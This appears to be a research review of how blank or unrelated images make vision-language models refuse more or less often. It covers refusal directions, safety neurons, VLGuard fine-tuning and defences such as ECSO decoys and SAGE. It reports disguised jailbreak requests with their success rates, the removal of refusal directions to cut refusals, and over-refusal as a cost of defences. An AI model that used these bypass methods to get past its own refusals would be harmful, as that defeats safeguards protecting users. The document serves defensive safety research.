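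About half of the image's effect therefore passes through the hidden state at a single position and layer. The rest may enter at later layers, since blocking attention in layers 18 to 26 alone lowered refusals by 15 points. Answer tokens can also attend to the image directly. Some of the effect may be missing because the researchers applied the same average difference to every request.

This is the strongest evidence that the image acts on the final decision, but it comes from only one model, which the image makes stricter. The harmful requests could not provide more evidence, because the model already refused 97 of 100 both with and without the image. Nobody has tested whether adding the blank image's difference to text-only requests would make MiMo-VL or the Clean checkpoint less strict.

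### Do images push the model out of reach of its safety training?

Developers build many vision-language models by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that has already had safety training on text. In an older explanation, Liu and colleagues propose that images move the hidden states away from the region where that training took place, so the model no longer refuses as it learned to.

One study examined the hidden state at the last input token in the top layer of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V. In a two-dimensional projection of these states, requests with text alone or with a written caption were clearly separate from requests with a blank, noisy or original picture. In this account, the picture's effect appears at the last input token, and even a picture without content produces it. Both points are consistent with the later blank-image tests.

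Liu and colleagues also moved the hidden states back to test whether the displacement weakens refusal, since separate clusters do not prove that it does. For each request, they estimated the image's effect by comparing the hidden states for the text alone with those for the same text plus a meaningless image. They then removed that effect at the last input token in every layer. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe. With text alone, it was 1.9%.

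| Picture | No correction | One correction for all requests | Separate correction for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Blank | 56.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The separate correction is almost guaranteed to work with a blank picture. If the meaningless image was also blank, the correction just restores the text-only hidden state at the last token. The single correction is better evidence because it uses the image's general effect across requests. Both results suggest that most of the image's effect in this model passes through the last input token.

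The account fails as a general explanation because it predicts that images weaken refusal, whereas the blank image made many later models stricter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the displacement itself raises refusals. Separate training of the vision and language parts cannot be the full reason either, because Gemma-4-31B, which its developers released as a natively multimodal model, also became stricter with a blank image in the tests by Li and colleagues. A narrower version of the account still fits the evidence, in which an image changes refusal by moving the hidden state at the end of the input, but whether refusals rise or fall depends on the model.

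### How far one direction generalises

If the presence of an image has a consistent effect inside a model, it should move the hidden state in a similar direction for every request and every picture. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested this at three layers in each of five models (15 combinations) in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

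Yin and colleagues found that adding an image moved the hidden state of every request at least partly along the average direction of the shift, at every layer they tested. Harmless images and jailbreak images moved it in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations and 0.95 at the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that layer, jailbreak images moved the state further than harmless ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly reflects the presence of an image, and the distance reflects how strongly the image affects the model. This fits the finding that a blank canvas and a photograph usually shift the refusal threshold by similar amounts.

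At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the average effect of harmless images from requests with jailbreak images raised refusal from 16% to 62%, while removing a random direction of the same size left it at 16%. Removing the average image effect worked clearly better than removing the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The size of that rise depends heavily on how refusal is measured. In the main results, an answer counts as a refusal if it opens with typical refusal words. When a language model judged the answers instead, refusal with the image was between 81% and 95% before the direction was removed, and removing it raised refusal by an average of 8 points, compared with 41 in the main results. By the judge's count, removing the direction still led to more refusals than removing a random one in 13 of the 15 combinations.

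Yin and colleagues selected requests that each model refused with text alone, so their experiment could only detect images that made models less likely to refuse. Many of the jailbreak pictures also contain part of the harmful request. The audit supports a consistent direction for the presence of an image, but its refusal rates provide little evidence about blank images.

The direction in which an image shifts the hidden state also overlaps with the direction that separates refused from answered text requests. The overlap had the same sign in all 15 combinations, with an average cosine of 0.35. That puts only about 12% of the squared length of the image's effect along the text direction, so most of the effect is unrelated to this measure of refusal. The 15 combinations also come from only five models, which makes the agreement in sign weaker evidence than the audit's statistical test implies.

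The audit labels this text direction a version of the method by Liu and colleagues. But they compared requests with and without an image, so the image direction is closer to their method.

Swapping the image directions of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B recovered essentially no refusals. The two models have hidden states of the same size, but their image directions were almost unrelated, with cosines below 0.04. Images could still act through the same process in both models, because separately trained models need not represent that process in the same coordinates.

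### Safety neurons and the image

Li and colleagues looked for neurons that cause refusal. They first selected neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that a model refused and safe ones that it answered. They then set each neuron to its average value for safe requests and kept the neurons for which this lowered the chance of a refusal much more than it did for randomly chosen neurons. They repeated the search twice, each time switching off the neurons they had already found, because other neurons can take over the same role.

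The search found between 48 and 130 text safety neurons per model, about 88 on average, which is less than 0.01% of all neurons. Switching them off also lowered refusal on a different set of harmful requests in all ten models, by 2 to 21 points. The same kind of search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures found between zero and nine per model, and their effects mostly did not carry over to new pictures.

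Li and colleagues also removed whole directions that separate harmful from safe inputs. They conclude that text safety lies in about five directions while visual safety needs at least 50. Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL give weaker support for the second number. Removing one visual direction lowered refusal by 30 points, compared with 5 for one random direction. Removing 50 visual directions lowered it by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random ones. The difference from random is 25 points for one direction and 28 for 50, so removing one direction already produces most of the specific effect.

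Li and colleagues suggest that the safety mechanism responds to the text and not the image, which seems to conflict with the blank-image tests. The blocking test shows that later tokens use information from the image and that this changes refusal. But the neuron search compared harmful pictures with safe ones, so anything common to all pictures would have cancelled out.

The two sets of results are compatible if the language model produces refusals mainly through neurons that respond to text, and an image changes the information that reaches those neurons. Li and colleagues say they did not examine attention patterns or the movement of information between tokens, which is the route that the blocking test identified. Comparing the activity of the text safety neurons with and without a blank image would test this explanation directly.

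Audio models provide some support for a shared refusal mechanism. Foo and Lee found that when Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken requests, removing a refusal direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect of removing one computed from speech. Removing the corresponding direction at the point where audio enters the language model had almost no effect. The speech contained the request itself, so the experiment does not show what irrelevant sound would do. The effect fell by about three quarters when the researchers used more natural harmless requests for comparison, so part of it came from wording.

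Internal measurements can also overstate changes in behaviour. In four audio models, Foo and Lee's intervention reduced the tendency to begin with a refusal by similar amounts, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from zero to 75%. Li and colleagues found that in some models, switching off the text safety neurons mainly removed the stock refusal phrases, and the models still declined in other words. The blocking test and the test of adding and removing the image's difference are more convincing because they measured changes in refusal itself.

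## Why do some models become stricter and others looser?

No study has explained why a blank image makes some models refuse more and others refuse less. Zhang and colleagues say their results show this difference but don't explain it. Their 22 settings include several groups of closely related models, and comparing these gives some evidence about four possible causes: training data, reasoning before the answer, model size, and how readily a model refuses without a picture. The evidence is limited because most of the related models differ in more than one way.

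### Training data

The two LLaVA-1.5-7B checkpoints are the most informative pair. They share an architecture and take the image before the request, but the blank image shifted the Clean checkpoint by −0.85 and the Mixed one by +0.48.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained the Clean and Mixed checkpoints for *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Their safety classifier flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training data as harmful. For the Clean checkpoint, they removed these samples and retrained the model without adding any safety examples. For the Mixed checkpoint, they added their own dataset, VLGuard, to the original training data. VLGuard made up about 0.3% of the final training stage.

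VLGuard has 977 harmful pictures with one instruction each, and 1,023 harmless pictures with one safe and one unsafe instruction each. In about two thirds of these roughly 3,000 examples, the model should decline or explain the harm. Pairing each harmless picture with both kinds of instruction keeps the model from learning to refuse because of what that picture shows. But the model can still learn that risky requests with a picture call for refusal, because every example in VLGuard has a picture.

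The two checkpoints differ in both the samples removed and the samples added, but the added ones probably matter more. On the unsafe, text-only prompts in XSTest, the original LLaVA complied 26.5% of the time, the Clean checkpoint 22.5% and the Mixed checkpoint 4.0%. In tests by Liu, Shang and colleagues, a blank image also made the original model much less safe. The Clean checkpoint therefore seems to have kept the original model's behaviour, and VLGuard seems to have reversed it.

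In the thresholds measured by Zhang and colleagues, only about two fifths of the Mixed checkpoint's added strictness is present without a picture. With text alone, *c* is +0.25 in the Clean checkpoint and −0.65 in the Mixed one, so the Mixed checkpoint is stricter by 0.90. With the blank image, the values are about +1.10 and −1.13, a difference of 2.23.

One explanation is that a model learns to associate refusal partly with the form of the input. The Clean checkpoint inherited its refusals from a language model trained on text, then learned to handle pictures mainly through ordinary tasks such as captioning, where it should answer. Training for the Mixed checkpoint also included about 2,000 risky or harmful examples with pictures.

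Another test by Zong and colleagues fits this explanation. Fine-tuning LLaVA on text-only safety examples reduced its compliance with one set of harmful text requests from 6.5% to zero. But when unsafe instructions came with harmless pictures, compliance fell only from 87.5% to 85.1%. Those instructions referred to the pictures, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding a picture.

### The same safety data in other models

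In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two newer models on VLGuard and gave them safe instructions in three forms. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Input | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 17.6 | 38.0 |
| White image | 42.2 | 48.7 |
| Related photograph | 32.6 | 42.5 |

Both models refused most often with the white image, as one would expect from the Mixed LLaVA checkpoint. However, Ding and colleagues don't report how the models responded to white images before the safety training, so we can't tell from the table whether training created the gap. The instructions also came from a test in which the picture matters, so some refusals may have been statements that information was missing. With the related photographs, both models handled more than 99% of the safe situations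 correctly before training and about 64% afterwards.

Ding and colleagues attribute the excess refusals to VLGuard's responses, most of which begin with "I'm sorry". They replaced the responses to the 2,000 unsafe examples with short explanations of the danger followed by safe replies, but kept the same pictures and requests. Qwen2-VL-7B then handled 91% of the safe situations correctly. The wording of a refusal therefore affects how broadly a model applies it, as Kim and Kim found in text-only models.

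The new responses made the model less cautious in unsafe situations too, where its accuracy fell from 62% to 23%. Before any safety training it had been 5%. If every wrong response in a safe situation counts as a refusal, the separation between safe and unsafe situations was 0.78 before training, 0.68 with the apologies and 0.61 with the explanations. The threshold *c* was 2.03, 0.03 and 1.05, in the same order. Both versions of VLGuard changed how often Qwen2-VL-7B refused, but neither made it better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

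VLGuard's effect also depends on the model. After the same fine-tuning with apologies, LLaVA-1.5-13B still handled 95% of the safe situations correctly.

### Accidental cues

Safety training can make a model rely on features that have nothing to do with harm. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied the Mixed checkpoint and found that VLGuard's questions were nearly always paired with answers when they opened with certain words, and mostly with refusals when they opened with others. Rewording a question to open with one of these words could change the model's decision in either direction. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) found that drawing coloured circles on a scene also changed models' safety decisions, even though the hazard stayed the same.

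The presence of a picture could also be such a cue, but a model couldn't learn it from VLGuard alone. VLGuard's questions have many different opening words, so a model can learn from them which words predict refusal. But all its examples have pictures, so a model can only learn that pictures matter by comparing them with text from elsewhere in its training. *Safety Mirage* makes it plausible that the Mixed checkpoint learned to use pictures as a cue, but neither study tested for this.

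### Reasoning before the answer

Results from Qwen3-VL-8B seem at first to show that reasoning reverses the effect of the blank image. With text alone, the Instruct edition, which answers directly, and the Thinking edition, which reasons first, refuse almost the same share of harmless requests, about half. With the blank image, the Instruct edition refuses more than three quarters of them and the Thinking edition just over a quarter.

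Other models do not repeat this pattern. The table covers the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Shift without reasoning | Shift with reasoning | Same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.52 | −0.54 | No |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | +0.64 | +0.76 | No |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.26 | +0.15 | Yes |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | −0.05 (unclear) | −0.64 | Yes |
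| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −0.85 | −0.95 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.11 (unclear) | −0.08 (unclear) | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.12 (unclear) | +0.03 (unclear) | Yes |

The value is higher with reasoning in four models and lower in three, so reasoning doesn't shift the threshold in a consistent direction. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL, the versions with and without reasoning are separately trained checkpoints, so any difference between them could come from the training instead of the reasoning.

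The five models with the same weights in both modes allow a cleaner comparison. Of these, only InternVL3.5 clearly changes direction between modes. Its response to matched filler also changes direction, so reasoning seems to alter how this model responds to added input in general. GLM's large difference between modes is mostly specific to the blank canvas. With photographs, GLM became clearly looser in both modes.

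Reasoning can therefore have a large effect in a particular model, and InternVL3.5 shows that a model's weights alone do not determine whether it becomes stricter or looser. The written reasoning might reveal why. For instance, a model might treat the picture as empty and ignore it, or take it as a sign that the user has left something out.

### Size

The four Instruct editions of Qwen3-VL allow a comparison by size within one family. The refusal rates are percentages, first with text alone and then with the blank image. The filler is the fixed passage from the first run.

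| Size | Harmless requests refused | Shift with blank image | Shift with one photograph | Shift with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40.0 → 74.1 | +0.73 | +0.86 | −0.05 |
| 4B | 46.9 → 61.3 | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| 8B | 50.3 → 77.6 | +0.52 | +0.53 | −0.08 |
| 32B | 40.6 → 42.5 | +0.09 | +0.16 | +0.37 |

All four models became stricter with an image, so size affected how far the threshold moved but not its direction. The threshold moved most in the smallest model and hardly at all in the largest, though it moved more in the 8B model than in the 4B one. The three sizes that Li and colleagues tested came out in the same order, although their 32B model became slightly looser, by about 0.1.

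With text alone, the 2B and 32B models refuse almost the same share of harmless requests, and both could have refused many more, so the small shift at 32B isn't due to a ceiling on the refusal rate. Irrelevant input does affect the 32B model, since filler shifts it much more than it shifts the three smaller models.

Results for large models from other developers are mixed. The blank image shifted Muse-Glimmer-30B by only +0.13, but Gemma-4-31B became much stricter in tests by Li and colleagues.

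### How readily the model refuses without a picture

A picture might pull every model towards the same middle position, making strict models looser and lenient models stricter. The text-only threshold *c*, which is high when a model refuses little, would then have a clear positive correlation with the shift.

Across the 22 settings, the correlation is only +0.09. Treating the settings as independent gives a 95% range of about −0.34 to +0.50, so a moderate relationship remains possible, but the starting threshold clearly doesn't determine the direction of the shift. The two editions of Qwen3-VL-8B start at −0.93 and −1.00 but move in opposite directions. MiMo-VL without reasoning starts at −0.69 and becomes looser by 0.85, while the Mixed LLaVA checkpoint starts at −0.65 and becomes stricter by 0.48.

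How well a model separates harmful from harmless requests when given only text also does not predict whether it becomes stricter or looser. The correlation between this ability and the shift is +0.10.

### Is the effect peculiar to safety?

Irrelevant material can also change answers that have nothing to do with safety. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on four sets of yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The passage made "yes" answers less common in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Introducing it as a caption that might relate to the picture usually made the effect larger. On one set, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of "yes" answers fell by 2.8 percentage points with the plain passage and by 41.7 with the introduction.

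They then measured each answer's margin *m*, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes". A straight line described the change well:

*m with the passage ≈ a × (m without it) + b*

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about whether an object is present, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The new margin is zero when the old one is 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. The model therefore still answered "yes" only if it had previously assigned "yes" nearly seven times the probability of "no". Most changed answers had been close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", just as a blank image mostly affects borderline requests.

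This pattern resembles a shift in the refusal threshold. An exact straight line with a positive slope moves the point where "no" becomes "yes", but it keeps the questions in the same order, from the surest "no" to the surest "yes", so the model gets no worse at telling the two apart. Only answers that depart from the line could make it worse.

The proposed mechanism suggests how an irrelevant input could push in either direction. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so added tokens take some of it from the original input. Under simplifying assumptions, the new margin is a weighted average:

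*new m ≈ λ × (original m) + (1 − λ) × (m of the added input)*

Here λ is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that stays on the original input. If the added input has a margin of zero, every margin shrinks but none changes sign, so no answer changes. Under this account, distraction alone can't turn answers into refusals, because the added tokens must also favour refusal.

If the account also applies to refusal, image tokens could push a model towards either refusing or answering a borderline request. They might push Gemma-3-12B towards refusing and MiMo-VL towards answering, perhaps because of how the developers trained each model. This is speculative, since Wang and colleagues did not study refusal and describe their account as incomplete even for yes-or-no questions. But a general tendency to say "no" under distraction cannot be the cause, because seven settings refused less with the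 blank image.

Irrelevant pictures also make models worse at answering text questions, though often only slightly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added unrelated photographs or plain black or white images to multiple-choice questions that needed only the text. They tested 15 models and found that these images noticeably lowered performance.

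Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, found that an unrelated picture lowered accuracy on science questions by 5.9 points in InternVL2-1B, 4.6 in the 2B model, 1.0 in the 8B model, 2.0 in the 26B model and only 0.5 in GPT-4o. When the question already had a picture, adding another raised accuracy by more than 6 points in two models trained for reasoning, but also in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so reasoning training doesn't explain the gain. In *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), a conversation about pictures had little effect on a later text-only task, and Qwen3-VL's performance rose by 0.85% after a single earlier exchange.

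Blank images changed refusal rates by up to 34 points, far more than unrelated pictures changed accuracy in these tests. This doesn't prove safety decisions are more sensitive, because the harmless OR-Bench requests were chosen to be borderline and the science questions were not. A fairer comparison would add the blank image to text questions on which the model is almost evenly divided between two answers.

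### An experiment that could decide

A quick first step would be to run the blank-image test on more versions of LLaVA-1.5. Zong and colleagues also trained versions that received VLGuard after their main training, and used both the 7B and 13B sizes. Testing these alongside the original model would separate the effect of VLGuard from that of removing harmful samples, but it would not show which feature of VLGuard matters.

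That requires training several copies of one model on the same safety requests and responses, changing only which requests come with a picture. The pictures would be varied photographs unrelated to the requests.

| Version | Harmful requests, all refused | Risky-sounding harmless requests, all answered | Expected shift if the pairing decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | With pictures | Without pictures | Stricter |
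| B | Without pictures | With pictures | Looser |
| C | Both with and without | Both with and without | Near zero |

The experimenters would train each version several times, since two checkpoints can differ by chance. They would then test every checkpoint on new harmful and harmless requests, presenting each request as text alone, with a blank image, with a photograph and with matched filler. The judge would record whether each refusal cites harm or missing information.

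If A becomes stricter and B looser, the pairing of pictures with refusals is enough to determine whether a model becomes stricter or looser. If all three versions change in the same direction, the cause must be in the original model or its earlier training. Researchers could test the other explanations with further versions that vary the proportion of harmful requests, the size of the model, or whether it reasons before answering, keeping pictures balanced as in version C.

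Cai and colleagues penalised a model when its output changed after the irrelevant part of the input changed, which made it more robust on ordinary questions. The same penalty could make refusals more consistent with and without a picture, but a smaller shift would not reveal why the picture affects refusals, because the penalty discourages the effect whatever its cause.

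## Can an irrelevant input serve as a defence?

A company that runs a model could try to make it stricter by attaching an unrelated picture to a request before the model receives it. This would backfire on some open models, because in the blank-image experiments a blank image made models less strict in seven of the 22 settings. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested unrelated pictures as a defence on five hosted models, using harmful requests that they had disguised to get past the models' refusals. An unrelated picture, which they call a decoy, hardly helped alone but sharply reduced successful attacks when combined with an existing defence called ECSO.

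### How ECSO works

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, designed ECSO for vision-language models that refuse less when they see a picture. It needs no training and has up to four steps:

1. The model answers the request and picture as usual.
2. The model receives the request with its own answer and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture, guided by the request.
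4. The model answers again from the request and the description. It no longer has the picture, and an instruction tells it to be harmless and ethical.

The design rests on two findings. On VLSafe, which pairs malicious questions with harmless pictures, four of five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, but all five nearly always did without the pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B also correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers as harmful or harmless, and including the picture hardly changed their accuracy.

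ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B by 71 percentage points on VLSafe. In one test, 95.4% of the model's answers were harmless with ECSO, compared with 81.9% when the model was given only text. ECSO removes the picture but also tells the model to be careful in the last step, and Gou and colleagues attribute the higher score to that instruction.

### Disguised requests with a decoy

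Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests in two ways, A and B. They sent each disguised request with and without a decoy, keeping the text the same. The decoy was a white strip with a typed sentence about a mountain landscape. The table shows attack success rates in percent under ECSO, first without the decoy and then with it.

| Model | Disguise A | Disguise B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 → 32 | 67 → 27 |
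| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 → 21 | 55 → 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 → 10 | 59 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 → 4 | 62 → 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 → 0 | 56 → 41 |

Without ECSO, the decoy changed attack success by between −9 and +1 points. With ECSO, the decoy lowered attack success by at least 29 points in every model except Claude. Anthropic's filter had already blocked most requests to Claude under disguise A, so there was almost no attack success left to reduce. The effect had the same direction under all four judges that scored the answers.

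### The decoy as a switch

In the software the researchers used, ECSO goes beyond its first step only if the request includes an image. Without one, the user gets the first answer. The table therefore compares ECSO switched off with ECSO switched on, so these results do not show that the picture makes a model more careful.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which measures how much a safeguard adds to a model's own refusals, confirms this with the same comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Disguise A succeeded 69% of the time with no defence and 68% under ECSO without an image, and the answers were identical for all 100 requests. With a decoy attached, the rate under ECSO was 5%.

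Zhang, Guan and colleagues offer the switch as a hypothesis because they cannot inspect the hosting companies' systems. But they ran ECSO in their own code, and their appendix describes the condition that checks for an image. Their control experiments also fit this explanation, since a blank canvas and a photograph worked about as well as the typed sentence. The decoy also helped ECSO on three open models without any company's filter, lowering attack success by 22 to 46 points in InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B and by 7 to 13 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

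The missing control is to run ECSO's later steps on the text alone. These steps don't seem to need a picture, since the model can judge its own answer without one, a description of a mountain adds nothing to an unrelated request, and the final step removes the picture anyway. If the text-only version worked equally well, a defender could get the same protection by changing one condition in the software.

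SAGE, another defence in the same study, can work well without an image. It tells the model to examine each request for hidden harm before answering. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, SAGE without an image cut the success rate of disguise A from 80% to 4%, compared with 32% for ECSO with the decoy. It also refused fewer harmless requests, 66% against 81%, although both rates are far too high for ordinary use. On GPT-4o-mini, ECSO with the decoy did better, refusing 14% of harmless requests compared with 59% for SAGE without an image.

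The size of ECSO's benefit is also uncertain. In the appendix's worked example, a user asks, in disguised form, how to make a pickup truck emit thick black smoke. But the prompt contains the plain request instead of the disguised one when the model judges its answer and when it writes the final one. A real service would have only the disguised text. If the experiment used the plain request throughout, the reductions in the table are probably too large.

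### The cost to harmless requests

The decoy alone made all five models refuse more harmless requests. The table gives refusal rates in percent for 100 undisguised harmless requests.

| Model | Text only | Decoy | Decoy and ECSO | SAGE, text only | SAGE and decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 20 | 14 | 59 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 79 | 81 | 66 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 21 | 28 | 47 | 76 |
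| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 78 | 78 | 91 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 62 | 63 | 14 | 22 |

ECSO added at most seven points to the effect of the decoy, so most of the additional refusals of harmless requests come from the picture. These refusals matter more than one would think from the attack results, because most users aren't attackers. If one in 1,000 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were a harmful request under disguise A, ECSO with the decoy would stop about 73 successful attacks in every 100,000 requests and cause about 67,000 additional refusals of harmless requests.

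It is unclear how many of these were real refusals, because the decoy may confuse a model into replying that the answer is not in the picture. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did not check the labelled refusals for such confusion, and they counted empty replies as refusals.

Two results suggest that confusion played some part. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 62% of requests with a blank canvas and 79% with the typed sentence, so the content of the decoy mattered. In Claude, adding SAGE to the decoy lowered refusals from 62% to 22%. SAGE directs attention to the request and tells the model to help if the request is safe, which could resolve confusion about the picture. It could also correct an excessive suspicion of harm, so this result doesn't settle the question. The reply fails the user in either case, but confusion would offer no protection against a harmful request that the model understands.

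The two tables also cannot show whether the decoy changed the models' ability to separate harmful from harmless requests, because the harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones were not. A decoy may make a model refuse more plain requests, both harmful and harmless, but have no effect on disguised ones because the model does not recognise them as risky. Testing this requires plain and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests.

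### Adding the decoy only to suspicious requests

Zhang, Guan and colleagues tried to avoid the extra refusals by attaching the decoy only when GPT-4.1-mini classified a request as disguised. All results below use ECSO. Each cell gives three percentages, in this order: without a decoy, with a decoy on flagged requests only, and with a decoy on every request.

| Model | Disguise A, attack success | Disguise B, attack success | Harmless requests refused |
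|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67, 18, 18 | 42, 36, 23 | 9, 10, 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76, 7, 7 | 59, 53, 4 | 4, 5, 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89, 10, 10 | 49, 42, 13 | 11, 11, 77 |

The detector caught nearly all requests under disguise A but only 12–16% under disguise B, and protection against disguise B nearly disappeared. It flagged at most 1% of the harmless requests, so refusals of these returned almost to the text-only level.

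A simple formula describes the trade-off. Let *r* be the share of disguised requests that the detector catches. If the caught requests are no easier or harder to defend against than the others, then

*attack success ≈ (1 − r) × success without the decoy + r × success with it*

For disguise B on GPT-4o-mini, an *r* of 0.14 gives a success rate of 0.86 × 59% + 0.14 × 4%, or about 51%, compared with the measured 53%. A better detector could improve the defence, but a better decoy could hardly do so because the success rate with the decoy is already only 4%.

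If the detector is reliable, a service could refuse every request it flags, and the decoy may not be needed. Under disguise A, that would stop nearly all attacks, while 7–18% still succeeded against the decoy. In this test, the service would also refuse at most about one harmless request in 100. A second check of flagged requests would be better for users who have an innocent reason to send encoded text, but it could run without the decoy. The detector's low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often it would flag those users' requests, because the harmless test requests were all in plain language.

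Designers of other defences also have to choose when to intervene. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless examples to every prompt made models less useful on ordinary tasks, so they used a risk detector to determine when to add them.

In a small test on one model with 50 requests, attacks designed with ECSO and the decoy in mind succeeded more often than attacks that were not, but still far less often than attacks on the undefended model.

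### Refusing more or recognising harm better

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a defence can reduce harmful answers. A safety shift makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, as a stricter refusal threshold would. Harmfulness discrimination increases the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

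To measure both, they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would refuse or comply with each request and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing. The table shows the average probability for each group and the distance between the two distributions, with one example of each type of defence.

| Defence | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
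| Reminder to be responsible | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Picture replaced with a caption | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Masked picture | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The reminder and the fine-tuning made refusal more likely for both harmful and harmless requests. Replacing the picture with a caption, as ECSO does in its last two steps, made refusal more likely only for harmful ones. By this measure, ECSO's method improves recognition of harm.

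The models' actual answers support this less clearly. On MOSSBench, a test of overcautious models, LLaVA-1.5-13B blocked 45% of harmful requests when a caption replaced the picture, up from 30%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 96% to 89%. Applying the threshold formulas to the results for two sizes of LLaVA on two benchmarks gives a shift of nearly +0.5 in all four cases and a change in separation of between −0.1 and +0.3. These figures are rough because the published rates are rounded and a blocked request is not always a refusal. They suggest that captioning mostly made the models stricter, with a smaller and less consistent gain in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

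Attack success alone cannot reveal this difference. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) examined defences that had brought attack success close to zero on several benchmarks. For example, VLGuard fine-tuning had lowered it from 90% to zero for LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of attacks. But the defended models also often refused to describe safe pictures or answer harmless questions, some of which came with a blank image. A few of those questions were missing a picture needed to answer them, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

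Guo and colleagues also built a sham defence by telling models to add an apology after each answer. Attack success, measured by searching for refusal phrases, fell almost to zero, although the models had been told to answer first. The same measure classified nearly all answers to harmless questions as refusals, yet InternVL2's accuracy on those questions fell only slightly.

The decoy results can mislead in a similar way. With SAGE and the decoy together, the Gemini models let through at most 2% of attacks, but they also refused 76–100% of harmless requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports nearly the same range, 74–100%, for the safest combination on these models.

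Guo and colleagues then tested a check in which a text-only model screens the request without the picture, and the vision-language model answers only if the request passes. On VLSafe, where the harm is entirely in the text, Llama-3.1-8B let through 0.7% of the malicious questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B without this check gave harmful answers to 58%. The check was much weaker when the harm depended on the picture. When the harm is in the text, at least, a separate text check can do what a decoy is meant to do. With two LLaVA models, it also preserved more helpfulness than safety fine-tuning did.

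### Adding noise or varying the input

Some defences change the input at random and compare the results. In randomised smoothing, a model processes many noisy copies of an input and a vote decides the output. According to *PDA* (2026), researchers developed it to classify images and later adapted it to text, for example by changing individual characters in a prompt or rewording the prompt. The idea is that an attack often depends on exact details, while the meaning of an ordinary request survives small changes.

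*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses added noise to defend vision-language models against adversarial pictures. The method makes nine noisy copies of a picture and generates an answer for each copy and for the original. It then sorts the ten answers into two groups by meaning and returns the most typical answer from the larger group. The researchers tested it with pictures whose pixels they had optimised to make each model comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 41% to 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

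This noise is meant to damage an optimised pattern, so the result may not carry over to pictures without one. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary noise made several models more likely to produce toxic text. They recommend noise only for models trained to handle it, combined with an image generator that first turns an optimised pattern into something closer to random noise.

Su and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the noise from that of the vote. A majority vote over ten answers can remove occasional harmful ones even if the noise does nothing. Performance on ordinary questions about pictures stayed close to its original level, but they did not test harmless requests that sound risky, which a model with a stricter threshold for refusal would refuse more often.

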